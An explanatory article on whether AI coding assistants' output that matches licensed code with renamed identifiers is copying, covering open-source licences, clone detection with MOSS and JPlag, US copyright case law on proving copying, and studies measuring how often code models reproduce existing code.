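# When AI-generated code that matches licensed source with renamed identifiers counts as copying

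## What a renamed copy is and which rules apply to it

AI coding assistants write code when a user describes a task or starts typing. Sometimes the code matches someone else's published program line for line, except that the variables and functions have different names. Courts decide whether the result is an unlawful copy under copyright law, while universities, employers and communities of programmers decide whether presenting it as one's own work is plagiarism. As of December 2026, no court has settled whether AI-written code of this kind infringes copyright, so anyone judging a case must reason from older law, the wording of licences and research on the models.

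### Two invented examples

Function A, below, is an invented example that converts a duration such as "2h30m" into seconds. Suppose a programmer wrote it and posted it in a public repository, an online folder where anyone can read the code.

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    total, digits = 0, ""
    for char in text:
        if char == "m":
            total, digits = total + 60 * int(digits), ""
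        elif char == "s":
            total, digits = total + int(digits), ""
        elif char == "h":
            total, digits = total + 3600 * int(digits), ""
        else:
            digits = digits + char
    total = int(total)
    return min(total, 90061)
```

Some time later a stranger asks an AI assistant for a function that turns durations into seconds, and gets this (also invented):

```python
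def to_seconds(spec):
    acc, buf = 0, ""
    for c in spec:
        if c == "m":
            acc, buf = acc + 60 * int(buf), ""
        elif c == "s":
            acc, buf = acc + int(buf), ""
        elif c == "h":
            acc, buf = acc + 3600 * int(buf), ""
        else:
            buf = buf + c
    acc = int(acc)
    return min(acc, 90061)
```

Both versions are source code, the form of a program that people can read. An identifier is a name that the programmer chooses for a variable, function or class. The first author chose five identifiers: `parse_duration`, `text`, `total`, `digits` and `char`. The AI version has five different ones in the same places. `int` and `min` are unchanged because they are part of Python itself. Given "2h30m", both versions return 9,000. Renaming identifiers consistently doesn't change what a program does, except in rare cases, such as when a program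 looks up its own variables by name while running.

The AI version shares three quirks with Function A. Function A tests for minutes first, then seconds, then hours, which is neither ascending nor descending order. It caps the answer at 90,061 seconds, or one day, one hour, one minute and one second, although reading durations doesn't require that limit. Its second-to-last line converts `total` to a whole number even though `total` already is one, so deleting the line would change nothing.

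Function B is a binary search, the standard way to find an item in a sorted list. It checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats. Only the wording of the code is made up for this example.

```python
def binary_search(items, target):
    low, high = 0, len(items) - 1
    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
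            return mid
        if items[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid - 1
    return -1
```

And the AI version:

```python
def find_index(values, wanted):
    left, right = 0, len(values) - 1
    while left <= right:
        centre = (left + right) // 2
        if values[centre] == wanted:
            return centre
        if values[centre] < wanted:
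            left = centre + 1
        else:
            right = centre - 1
    return -1
```

These two match as perfectly as the two versions of Function A. But textbooks have printed more or less this function for decades, and a competent programmer could easily write it again from memory.

Researchers who study duplicated code would call both pairs "Type II" clones. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) summarises their classification, in which a Type II clone is code that differs from an earlier program in its identifiers. The looser term "near-copy" also covers changed comments, new spacing and other small edits. Neither term distinguishes Function A from Function B, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in telling them apart.

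### How a model comes to write someone else's code

A coding assistant runs on a language model, a large mathematical function that predicts text. Its developers train it on source code, much of it from public repositories, broken into short fragments called tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After training on billions of lines, the model can write code by repeatedly predicting the next token, picking a likely one, and adding it to the text. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), programmers who sued over the assistant Copilot described it as finding the "most statistically likely completion" of what the user has typed.

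Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as how loops look in Python or what tends to follow an opening bracket. But training rewards only good prediction, and for some passages the best prediction is the passage itself. Researchers call it memorisation when a model can output stretches of its training data exactly or nearly so. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that code models are more likely to memorise snippets that occur often in the training data, though they also memorise some that are complex and less common. *Open Source, Hidden Costs*, a review by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that about 70% of the code on GitHub, the largest hosting service for open-source software, consists of clones of existing code. A model can produce a renamed copy by combining a memorised passage with names from the user's own file. If that file already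 has a variable called `spec`, the model is likely to use `spec` wherever the original had `text`, and it can still reproduce the rest of the passage.

### What the licences ask for

By default, the author of a program controls who may copy or change it. An open-source licence gives everyone permission to use, change and share the code on stated conditions. One of the most common conditions, as the Ninth Circuit noted, is attribution. Under it, anyone who passes on the code, or something derived from it, must include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice. The conditions that might apply to the stranger with the AI version of Function A depend on which licence the original author chose.

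*The MIT License*, published by the Open Source Initiative, lets anyone use, modify, publish and sell the software, provided that they include the copyright notice and the permission notice in "all copies or substantial portions" of it. It does not define "substantial". If Function A is everything its author published, the stranger who shares a copy plainly has to include the notices. If it is thirteen lines from a library of fifty thousand, it is less obvious whether the notices are required, but including them anyway takes almost no effort.

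Apache 2.0 has more conditions than MIT. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License* applies them to copies "with or without modifications". Anyone who distributes a copy must include the licence text, mark any changed files as changed, and keep the source's copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. If the project has a NOTICE file, the copy must also include the credits in it. A renamed Function A would therefore need its author's notices and a statement that the file was changed. Like MIT, Apache 2.0 lets recipients use the code in closed-source products.

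The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), or GPL, is a "copyleft" licence, meaning that anyone who distributes a modified version must offer it under the same licence. According to its preamble, distributors must give recipients the same freedoms they received, including access to the source code. Modified versions must also be marked as modified. Companies worry about this licence most. If Function A is under the GPL, and the AI version counts as a copy or adaptation of it, a firm that builds those thirteen lines into a program and sells it may have to offer the source of the whole program.

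In each case the duty falls on the person who shares the code, who may not know the duty exists. A programmer who copies a file from a repository can at least see the notice at the top, but the assistant's user sees a function with no header. Li and colleagues name lack of awareness as a frequent cause of licence violations even in ordinary reuse, where the notice is visible.

A licence is a permission, so all these conditions bind only someone who needs permission under copyright law. The GPL includes this limit in its definition of "modify", which the Free Software Foundation words as copying from a program or adapting it in a way that requires copyright permission.

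### What copyright covers

In the United States, *Title 17—Copyrights* of the U.S. Code protects "original works of authorship" and counts programs among literary works. According to the committee report that accompanied the 1976 Copyright Act, printed with the statute, originality does not require novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit, so Function A's clumsiness does not disqualify it.

More importantly, copyright protects only expression, the particular form an author gives to a work, and not the ideas in it. Section 102(b) excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Congress had software in mind, because some people feared that copyright in a program would let its author control its methods as well as its text. The committee answered that the programmer's expression is protectable but the processes in the program are not. Under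 its examiners' manual, the U.S. Copyright Office (2021) therefore refuses to register a program's algorithm, logic, functions or system design. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, likewise limits copyright to the expression of an idea or fact.

This is a serious obstacle for Function B. Anyone may use binary search, and a programmer who writes it in Python in the ordinary way has little to choose except the names. Function A leaves more room for choice. Anyone may write code that reads a duration one character at a time, but whoever wrote this function chose the order of its tests and its cap, and could have chosen differently. It is unclear whether such small choices, in only thirteen lines, add up to enough expression for copyright to protect.

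Copyright in protected expression covers much more than word-for-word duplication. Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, distribute copies and prepare derivative works, which are works based on it, such as adaptations. A derivative work must incorporate some portion of the original. According to the committee report, imitation also counts as reproduction, and even "wide departures or variations" infringe if the later work takes the author's expression and not merely the ideas. Independent creation, which means arriving at the same code without taking it from the earlier program, does not infringe, however exact the match.

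### Two claims about the same output

One side argues that a near-copy remains a copy despite small edits. The committee report supports this fairly directly, and intuitively, a novel with every character renamed is the same novel. Similarly, when someone tries to register a new version of an old program, the U.S. Copyright Office does not treat "only a few minor changes" as enough to make a new work. That rule concerns registration, not infringement, but someone who renamed the identifiers in Function A by hand would have a hard time registering the result as their own.

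The Apache Software Foundation's *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing* goes further. It tells users that even after they change every single line of Apache code, the result is still based on the foundation's licensed code, and that failing to acknowledge this "would be stealing". This makes the licensor's expectations clear, but it probably overstates the law. A program that starts from Apache code can be rewritten until none of the original expression remains, and then it is hard to see what copyright would still protect. Renaming the identifiers changes far less. It can remove some of the expression, because well-chosen names can be part of it, but it leaves the structure and every statement in place.

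The opposing claim is that a model writes new code from general patterns. On this view, it generates a function token by token without a source file open, and the result resembles an existing program only when the task has a natural solution that many people have found. There is evidence that this is usually true. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared methods written by ChatGPT with a dataset of copyleft code and found that most were significantly different, with only an occasional close match. Giving ChatGPT more context often made no difference to the similarity, but in several cases raised it. The models tested were older than the ones people use now, and the rarity of matches does little to help someone whose code does match.

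That a model generates code one token at a time is weak evidence that it didn't copy. A person who has memorised a poem also writes it out one word at a time, with no book open, and the result is still the poem. The test is whether the passage came from the earlier work. Meeus and colleagues draw the same distinction for researchers. When output resembles training data, the model has either reproduced something it memorised or reached a natural solution independently. Both happen, so both claims can be right about different outputs of one model. An independent solution fully explains Function B, but for Function A it would have to explain why a model that hadn't drawn on the original produced the number 90,061.

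### Plagiarism is a separate question

Plagiarism means presenting another's work as one's own without the credit that a community's rules require, whereas copyright concerns permission. Universities, journals, employers and project maintainers each decide what counts as plagiarism, and their rules vary a good deal. The penalty is typically a failing grade, a retracted paper, a rejected contribution or a lost job. Professionals commonly use a binary search without naming a source, but a student who was told to write one unaided and submits an AI assistant's version as their own may be penalized, even though nobody owns any part of it.

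The rules on copyright and plagiarism overlap in places. Attribution conditions make credit a legal duty, and some short open-source licences forbid users to claim that they wrote the original. But copying can break one set of rules without breaking the other. If the author of Function A had given up all rights in it, a student who copied it and signed it would commit plagiarism without infringing copyright. If Function A were instead under the GPL and its expression were protected, a company that shipped the renamed version in a closed product would infringe copyright even if it displayed the author's name on the opening screen.

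## Comparing two programs when the names have changed

Someone has to notice that two programs match before anyone can argue about permission or credit. When only the names differ, a person comparing the programs side by side will usually see the match within a minute. It is harder to find the pair among millions of files or a few hundred student submissions. Software does this by converting each program to a form that ignores names, then reporting a similarity percentage. People tend to conclude more from that percentage than it justifies.

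### Four types of clone

Researchers sort duplicated code into four types, which Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, define roughly as follows:

- Type I clones differ only in layout and comments.
- Type II clones also differ in names, data types or literal values, meaning numbers and quoted text written directly into the code.
- Type III clones also have added, removed or changed statements.
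- Type IV clones do the same job with differently structured code.

The AI version of Function A would still be a Type II clone if the model had also changed the cap from 90,061 to 100,000. It would be a Type III clone if the model had added a line that printed a warning.

The boundary between Type III and Type IV clones is vague. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) points out that clones have no formal definition and that definitions of the types vary. According to *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025), one workaround is to sort the doubtful pairs into bands by similarity, which puts weak Type III clones and Type IV clones together in the band below 50%.

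### Exact text matching

The simplest method compares the text directly. This finds Type I clones once the tool has stripped comments and spacing, but it fails when identifiers are renamed. Of the thirteen lines in Function A, only `else:` is the same in the AI version. Function B keeps two of its eleven lines, `else:` and `return -1`. Pasting either AI version into a code search engine would probably not find the original. Searching for an unusual literal would work better, since few programs contain the number 90061 and renaming doesn't change it.

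### Fingerprinting with MOSS

Normalisation gets around renaming. The tool replaces every identifier with a neutral placeholder and compares what is left. MOSS, a service that has checked programming assignments for plagiarism since 1997, works this way. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, set out its method in 2003. The line `total = int(total)` from Function A, which reads `acc = int(acc)` in the AI version, is enough to show the steps:

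1. Replace the chosen names with `V` and delete the spaces. Both lines become `V=int(V)`.
2. Cut the text into k-grams, which are overlapping strings of k characters. If k is 5, both lines give `V=int`, `=int(`, `int(V` and `nt(V)`. Without normalisation, the two lines would have only `=int(` in common.
3. Hash each k-gram, which means turning it into a number by a fixed formula, so that equal strings always get equal numbers.
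4. Winnow the hashes by keeping only the smallest in every window of w consecutive hashes. If the hashes run 77, 74, 42, 17, 98 and w is 4, there are two windows and 17 is the smallest in both, so one fingerprint serves for both.

Two programs that share a fingerprint almost certainly share a passage. Winnowing makes it practical to search large collections because it keeps only about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes on random data. In a test on 500,000 web pages, with k at 50 and w at 100, it reduced 1.9 billion hashes to 38.5 million.

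The method also guarantees that any shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters leaves a common fingerprint, because the choice within a window depends only on the window's contents. An older approach, which kept every hash divisible by a chosen number, had no such guarantee and skipped a stretch of nearly 30,000 characters in the same test. Neither approach detects matches shorter than k characters. This is deliberate, because very short matches are mostly common idioms.

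Using one placeholder for everything loses some information. `total = int(total)` and `total = int(digits)` both turn into `V=int(V)`, although they do different things. A stricter test is whether a single consistent renaming turns one program into the other, and both AI versions pass it. Schleimer and colleagues tried a similar technique in early versions of MOSS, but found that a single placeholder worked just as well if they increased k by one.

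### Tiling with JPlag

*Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002) describes another widely used plagiarism detector. JPlag converts each program into a string of structural tokens, such as "begin method", "assign" and "call", and discards names, comments, layout and literal values.

JPlag then looks for the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs and marks it as matched. It repeats this with the unmarked tokens until no shared run reaches a minimum length. The default minimum was 9 tokens in 2002. For Python it is now 12, according to Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. The matched runs are called tiles, and the score is the share of both programs that they cover:

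similarity = 2 × matched tokens ÷ (tokens in one program + tokens in the other)

Other tools compare syntax trees, the branching structures that record which expression belongs to which statement and which statement is inside which loop. Renaming identifiers changes some labels on the tree but not its shape, so comparing shapes gives the same result before and after.

### The calculation for Functions A and B

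In the table below, a token is a single name, number, quoted string, operator or punctuation mark. Spacing and line breaks don't count. These tokens are finer than JPlag's and different from the fragments a language model reads. The 5-grams are runs of five tokens, and the tiling score uses JPlag's formula with a minimum run of 12 tokens.

| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each version | 93 | 67 |
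| Tokens that are chosen names | 27 | 22 |
| Longest shared run before normalisation | 5 | 5 |
| Shared 5-grams before normalisation | 4 of 89 (4%) | 2 of 63 (3%) |
| Tiling score before normalisation | 0% | 0% |
| Longest shared run after normalisation | 93 | 67 |
| Shared 5-grams after normalisation | 89 of 89 (100%) | 63 of 63 (100%) |
| Tiling score after normalisation | 100% | 100% |

Renaming changed only 27 of the 93 tokens in Function A, leaving 71% identical. But the changed names are scattered through the code, so no shared run is longer than five tokens. Runs that short don't count, and the tiling score before normalisation is zero. After normalisation replaces every name with `V`, the whole function is one shared run, and the score is 2 × 93 ÷ (93 + 93), or 100%.

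The scores for Function B are just as high, but they are much weaker evidence of copying. A student who has never seen Function B could write a binary search with different names and with `elif` in place of the second `if`. That one token splits the match into runs of 44 and 22 tokens, so the score is 2 × 66 ÷ 134, or 98.5%, even though the student copied nothing.

Independent solutions to Function A's task can look quite different from it. Here is one more invented version, by a programmer who has never seen Function A:

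```python
def duration_seconds(value):
    units = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    seconds, number = 0, ""
    for ch in value:
        if ch in units:
            seconds += int(number) * units[ch]
            number = ""
        else:
            number += ch
    return seconds
```

It has 59 tokens. After normalisation, the only run of 12 or more tokens it shares with Function A is 14 tokens long, and it sets up two variables and starts the loop. The score is 2 × 14 ÷ (93 + 59), or 18%. A score of 100% is therefore surprising for Function A but close to the expected score for Function B. A score is only informative when compared with the scores of independent solutions.

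Even for Function A, the score leaves out some of the best evidence, because JPlag ignores literal values and the contents of expressions. Under its 2002 rules, a version that tested for hours first and capped the answer at 100,000 would produce the same tokens as the original. Of the three quirks in Function A, only the pointless conversion to a whole number would affect the tokens.

### How well detectors withstand editing

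Renaming alone doesn't lower a JPlag or MOSS score, because both tools discard names before comparing programs. Prechelt and colleagues tested this with volunteers who tried to disguise a posted program, most of them for between 7 and 40 minutes. The volunteers renamed identifiers 44 times, to no effect. With a cutoff at 50% similarity, JPlag caught 92% of the plagiarised pairs in the sets built on longer programs, which averaged 263 lines, and 73% in those built on programs of about 43 lines.

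Renaming is more likely to cause errors in detectors that learn from examples, because many of them use the names as input. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which substitute names caused errors in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two neural models trained on code. In their own study, they applied up to 51 kinds of edits that preserve behaviour, including renaming, to one program in each pair of Java or C programs. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones found.

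Among detectors other than general-purpose language models, 25 combinations of detector and dataset started above 90%, and 21 of them lost at least ten points when the researchers applied all the edits. CodeBERT fell from 94% to 20% on solutions to Google's Code Jam contest. These results don't isolate the effect of renaming, but the older token methods still look like the safer choice for a plain renamed copy.

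Token methods have trouble when someone changes the statements. JPlag's 2002 rules reduce Function B to about sixteen tokens. Adding one useless assignment between its two `if` statements would split these into two runs of eight. Both would be too short to count even under the old minimum of nine, so the score would drop from 100% to zero. A longer program needs many such edits, which used to take more work than doing the coursework honestly, but software can now make them automatically.

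Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, measured the damage on six sets of student programs in Java and C++. They disguised copies automatically and compared them with their sources in JPlag:

| Disguise | Median similarity to the source, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Useless statements inserted | 5% to 20% |
| Automated refactoring (restructuring that preserves behaviour) | 14% to 35% |
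| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 20% to 67% |

Unrelated solutions to the same assignments had medians between 0% and 16%, so many of the disguised copies were hard to tell from honest work.

Further normalisation can undo some of this. When Sağlam and Schmid removed statements that had no effect and put the others in a standard order, the median similarity for Java copies with inserted statements rose back to 97% or more. Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Same Same But Different*, also converted loops, conditions and single-use variables to standard forms. Afterwards, the medians for refactored copies and unrelated programs were 76 to 92 percentage points apart. The same treatment made almost no difference against GPT-4's edits.

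Moumoula and colleagues tested coding agents that are newer than GPT-4 and can edit files and run tests on their own. They had the agents rewrite six copyleft Python projects with access to the original code. On one project, they asked five agents for a line-level rewrite with new identifiers and the same file layout. The median similarity to the original was 64%, but results ranged from 16% to 99.5%. A model asked to do little more than rename identifiers can therefore edit the code much more heavily.

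The researchers also asked for 54 rewrites with a completely new architecture, and the median similarity score fell to 12.6%. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored 10.5% or less against their own originals. Results varied widely between identical runs. One agent, given the same project and prompt three times, produced rewrites that scored 48%, 2% and 39%. Anyone who wants a low score can rerun the agent and publish the lowest-scoring rewrite. This matters because the maintainer of the Python library chardet has cited a low JPlag score in a licensing dispute.

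Moumoula and colleagues conclude that a high score is evidence of copying, while a low score isn't evidence either way. This seems right for whole projects, which is what they studied. For code as short and standard as Function B, a high score is only weak evidence of copying.

Some researchers compare the compiled programs instead of the source code. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026) investigates whether k-grams from executable files still reveal a copy after a language model has rewritten the source. Comparing compiled programs might catch more disguised copies, but it wouldn't help with Function B, where the two programs would match whether or not anyone copied.

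### False alarms

Short programs cause false alarms because there are few ways to write them. One exercise that Prechelt and colleagues used, multiplying permutations, took students about 43 lines and left little room for variation. With the cutoff at 50%, JPlag flagged eleven pairs, and seven of them were false alarms. The other four counted as copying, but the researchers suspected that those students had at most worked together for part of the task. On three sets of longer programs, JPlag raised no false alarms.

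Minimum sizes filter out only the shortest matches. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* gives the smallest recognisable clone as six lines or 50 tokens, and Function B meets both minimums.

Conventional code causes the same problem at any length. Two programs may share a standard licence header or the skeleton that a teacher handed out, and two projects that use the same code generator will share its output. MOSS lets users submit such material in advance and discards any match with it, but this only works for boilerplate that someone has thought to submit.

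Programs can also be similar because AI wrote them. Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4 solve three of the assignments repeatedly from the instructions alone. The median similarity was 20% to 33% between its solutions and 0% to 6% between students' own programs. So two students who ask the same assistant for help may hand in noticeably similar work without seeing each other's.

### Why no percentage settles the legal question

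Researchers don't agree on a percentage above which code counts as a copy, even for their own purposes. Prechelt and colleagues used a cutoff of 50% for JPlag and 30% for MOSS on the same programs, because MOSS generally gives lower scores. The study that compared methods written by ChatGPT with copyleft code treated a JPlag score of 70% as a match. Sağlam and Schmid argue that no universal threshold can work, because scores are distributed differently in every collection of programs.

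The score also depends on what the tool divides by. Suppose a company pastes all 93 tokens of Function A into a program of 9,300 tokens. JPlag's formula gives 2 × 93 ÷ (93 + 9,300), or about 2%, although the company took the entire function. Dividing the matched tokens by the length of Function A gives 100%. Both figures are correct, and each side in a dispute would presumably cite the one that supports its case.

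Copyright law has no such threshold either, and it is hard to see how it could adopt one. The tools give every matching token equal weight, but copyright protects only expression. Function B may get a perfect score even if anyone is free to write all the code that matches, and a program that scores 2% may contain a complete copy of something protected. The score also can't show who copied from whom, or whether both programs came from a third.

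Sağlam and Schmid insist that a person always inspect the flagged programs before anyone draws a conclusion. Schleimer and colleagues likewise found percentages much less useful than the matching passages marked in the original text.

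## Showing that matching code was copied

Independent creation doesn't infringe, so an author who finds matching code still has to show that it was copied. American courts call this "copying in fact", and they usually have to infer it because there are rarely witnesses. An AI assistant may leave a complete record of the session. But copying may still be hard to prove, because the user may never have heard of the original and the developers of most commercial models keep their training data secret.

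### What a claimant has to prove

In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the US Supreme Court required a claimant to prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. A work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. The Court gave the example of two poets who know nothing of each other and write identical poems. Each poet can hold a copyright, and neither infringes the other's because neither copied the other's poem.

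*Feist* involved clear evidence of copying. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had planted fictitious listings in its directory, and four of them appeared in a rival directory that Feist published. Feist couldn't have found those listings through independent research, because the subscribers didn't exist. Infringement requires copying in fact, but the copied material must also be original expression. The listings Feist took weren't, so it won the case.

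Most claimants have no planted listings. *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a Ninth Circuit case about the opening of "Stairway to Heaven", describes the usual way to prove copying indirectly. The claimant shows that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works share similarities one wouldn't expect from independent work. These similarities needn't be extensive or involve anything copyright protects, so a shared pointless line or wrong number is enough. British courts also infer copying from shared mistakes, as in *Ibcos Computers v. Barclays* (1994).

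Access means a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the work. Claimants prove it by tracing a chain of events from the work to the defendant, or by showing that the work was widely available. In *Skidmore* the Ninth Circuit abandoned its "inverse ratio rule", under which strong proof of access could make up for weaker similarity. One of its reasons was that access means less and less when so much is available online on demand. That reason is even stronger for a model trained on a large share of the world's public code. If access alone reduced the similarity required, almost every programmer would need to show less similarity to claim that almost any output was copied from their code.

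Claimants who can't prove access need stronger similarities. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, required similarities so striking that they rule out independent creation. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) says courts consider how unusual or complex the matching parts are and whether the same errors appear in both works. This version of the test suits AI output because outsiders often can't find out what a model was trained on.

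The defendant can respond with evidence of independent creation, and the claim fails if the court believes it. This evidence could include dated drafts, a commit history that shows the function being written line by line, or matching solutions written by other people.

### Copying without knowing it

Someone who copies without realizing it still infringes. In *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), a federal judge in New York held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", an earlier hit by the Chiffons. The two songs used the same two short motifs in nearly the same pattern, with a grace note in the same place. The judge did not believe that Harrison had copied deliberately, but found that he had heard the earlier song and subconsciously reproduced it. The Second Circuit upheld the finding of infringement in 1983.

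The decision rests on the rule that civil copyright infringement doesn't require intent. The claimant's loss is the same whether the copier was dishonest or forgetful, and a defence of forgetfulness would be easy to invent and very hard to disprove. An innocent copier still infringes, but may owe less in damages.

A user whose model outputs a memorised function without its header is in a worse position than Harrison, who could at least have asked himself whether the tune was familiar. A user who has never seen the original has nothing to remember, and asking the assistant is unreliable. When Xu, Gao and colleagues asked models for the licence of code the models had just reproduced, GPT-4o gave the right one in 74% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in none. For copyleft code, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave any right answers, in two of five cases.

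### Two routes from the original to the output

An assistant can reproduce a program because its model memorised the program during training or because the assistant read the program during the task. Many assistants now work as agents that open files, search the web and read the source code of installed libraries. An agent asked for a duration parser may find one in a library on the user's disk, read it, and write out the same function with names that suit the user's project. The user may also have pasted the original into the conversation and forgotten about it.

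The second route, retrieval, is easier to prove. A session log typically lists the files the agent opened, the pages it fetched and the text they contained. If the original is in the log and a renamed version appears in the output two minutes later, that is strong evidence of copying. A complete log showing that the agent opened nothing relevant rules out retrieval. Logs can be incomplete, and users delete them, so anyone who expects a dispute should save the log early.

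Memorisation takes more investigation to show. The most direct evidence is a copy of the program in the training data, which anyone can look for if the developer has published the data. Otherwise, a claimant may have to ask a court to order access. Dates can rule out memorisation, because a model can't have memorised a program first published after its training data was collected. A match with newer code therefore points to retrieval, a common source or independent creation.

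Researchers have tried to detect what code a model was trained on without access to its training data. Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Trained Without My Consent*, argue that clone detection can't establish infringement when the training set is secret. They trained a classifier to judge from a program's distinctive features whether it was in a model's training data. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) examines how well existing detection methods work on code models, including when someone has renamed or edited the code. Even a perfect detector would prove only access, by showing that the program was in the training data, and the claimant would still have to link the program to the disputed output.

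Repeated prompting can help show that matching code was copied. The investigator gives the same model the same request many times, with web and file access switched off, and counts how often the distinctive features reappear. If they keep appearing, the model is probably reproducing them from memory. The investigator then needs a comparison, ideally a similar model that was not trained on the program. If that model produces the same features just as often, the task may call for them. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a feature that never appears in 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%.

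### Whether the model's access counts as the user's

Proof that the model had access to the original code may not establish that the user did, and the user is usually the person who publishes the generated code. No court has decided whether the model's access can be attributed to a user who never saw the original.

The user can argue that access has always meant the defendant's own opportunity to see the work. In *Art Attacks Ink v. MGA Entertainment* (2009), the Ninth Circuit required a reasonable possibility, not just a bare one, that the defendant had this opportunity. The claimant's designs were on its website, but the court found that this was not enough. A programmer who can show that she never visited the repository therefore seems to have a good answer to a claim that she had access.

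Courts ask about access because it helps them decide whether the later work came from the earlier one, and expression can reach the later work through an intermediary. In *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944), the Second Circuit held a magazine publisher liable for a story whose author had taken material from another writer's screenplay, although the publisher knew nothing about the copying. The author's access was enough. With an AI coding assistant, the chain runs from the repository to the training data, then to the model, the output and the user's program, and there may be evidence for every link.

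The user also has trouble claiming independent creation. She can testify that she didn't copy the function, but she didn't write it either, so her testimony doesn't show where it came from. And if the model's access never counted, anyone could hide a program's origin by having an assistant reproduce it. A court will therefore probably treat the output as copied if the model had access to the original and the similarities are distinctive enough. The analogy to *De Acosta* is imperfect because the author in that case, unlike a model, was a person who could be sued alongside the publisher.

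### How often models reproduce existing code

Several groups have measured how often this happens. Their rates range from a fraction of a percent to 75%, mostly because they counted different things.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *CODEIPPROMPT*. They collected about 4 million licensed repositories and extracted more than 179,000 prompts, each made up of a function's opening line and the accompanying comment. They gave these to ten models and compared the output with the original code, using JPlag and a second detector, Dolos, which compares syntax trees. They counted a score above 50% as a match, a cutoff they chose after nine experienced programmers had each judged 200 pairs.

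For the commercial products of the time, the chance of at least one match in 50 generations was 61% for GPT-4, 64% for Copilot, 65% for ChatGPT and 75% for Codex. If the draws were independent, a 61% chance over 50 draws would mean that only about 1.9% of draws matched, because 1 − (1 − 0.019)^50 is roughly 0.61. For Codex, the share would be about 2.7%. Yu and colleagues also scored each prompt by the best of ten outputs, so the rate for a single output was probably lower.

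A match at that cutoff doesn't establish copying, as one of the researchers' own checks shows. They prompted open models with code from various training sets, after removing repositories that the sets shared. One small model, CodeGen-350M, matched code from its own training set within five generations 94% of the time, compared with 34% and 28% for the training sets of two other model families. The gap is good evidence of memorisation, but the model still matched code it supposedly had no access to in about a third of cases.

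*LiCoEval* tried to find a standard that independent creation wouldn't meet. Xu, Gao and colleagues used WizardCoder, a model with public training data, and took 10,000 Python functions from that data and another 10,000 that it had almost certainly not seen. For each function, they supplied everything above the body (header comments, imports, opening line and description) and had the model write the rest. Some outputs for simple unseen functions matched the original perfectly. So the researchers added conditions until no unseen function qualified:

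- The original has more than ten lines in its body.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, is above 3.
- The text of the two versions is more than 60% similar on at least one of three measures.
- They share at least one identical comment.

Of the functions in the training data, 24 met the standard. The researchers had fitted the standard to these results, so they tested it on 20,000 new functions with two models. Thirty-three outputs met it, all for functions from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers reviewed the 33 pairs of output and original function without knowing where they came from. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation for 32 pairs. The standard is strict and misses many copies, but the matches that meet it are convincing evidence of copying.

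Xu, Gao and colleagues then tested 14 models on 4,187 functions from widely reused files. The share of strikingly similar outputs ranged from zero to 2.17%. Among the three models that were best at programming, it was 0.88% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 1.12% for GPT-4o and 2.01% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* used a looser test on 6,917 copyleft Java methods, each at least ten lines long. GPT-4 Turbo received only each method's opening line and description, and produced five answers. The answers averaged more than 70% similarity to the original in JPlag for 1.48% of methods, and the best answer passed 70% for 3.35%. The study had no comparison group of methods absent from the model's training data, so some of these matches may be independent solutions.

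In the researchers' own example, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced a method called `minimumBribes` with a JPlag score of 100%, including the message "Too chaotic". They thought this would be hard to do from the description alone. But `minimumBribes` is a well-known exercise on the practice site HackerRank, and its instructions require programs to print "Too chaotic". The message is therefore poor evidence that the code came from this repository, though the model may well have memorised a solution.

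In 2026, Meeus and colleagues tested whether models had memorised matching code by comparing each model with a reference model, usually an earlier version that hadn't yet trained on the data in question. They tested four open models on functions of 10 to 50 lines in five languages, prompting them with up to 250 tokens of the original file. They counted a function as memorised only if the later model reproduced it and the earlier one didn't.

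On one set of Python functions, the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 produced nearly verbatim copies in 1.6% of cases, but its reference model did so in 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions met the definition of memorised. The other matches could be boilerplate, or code that the reference model had also seen in some form. Across all the tests, models had memorised 0.3% to 1.0% of functions nearly verbatim.

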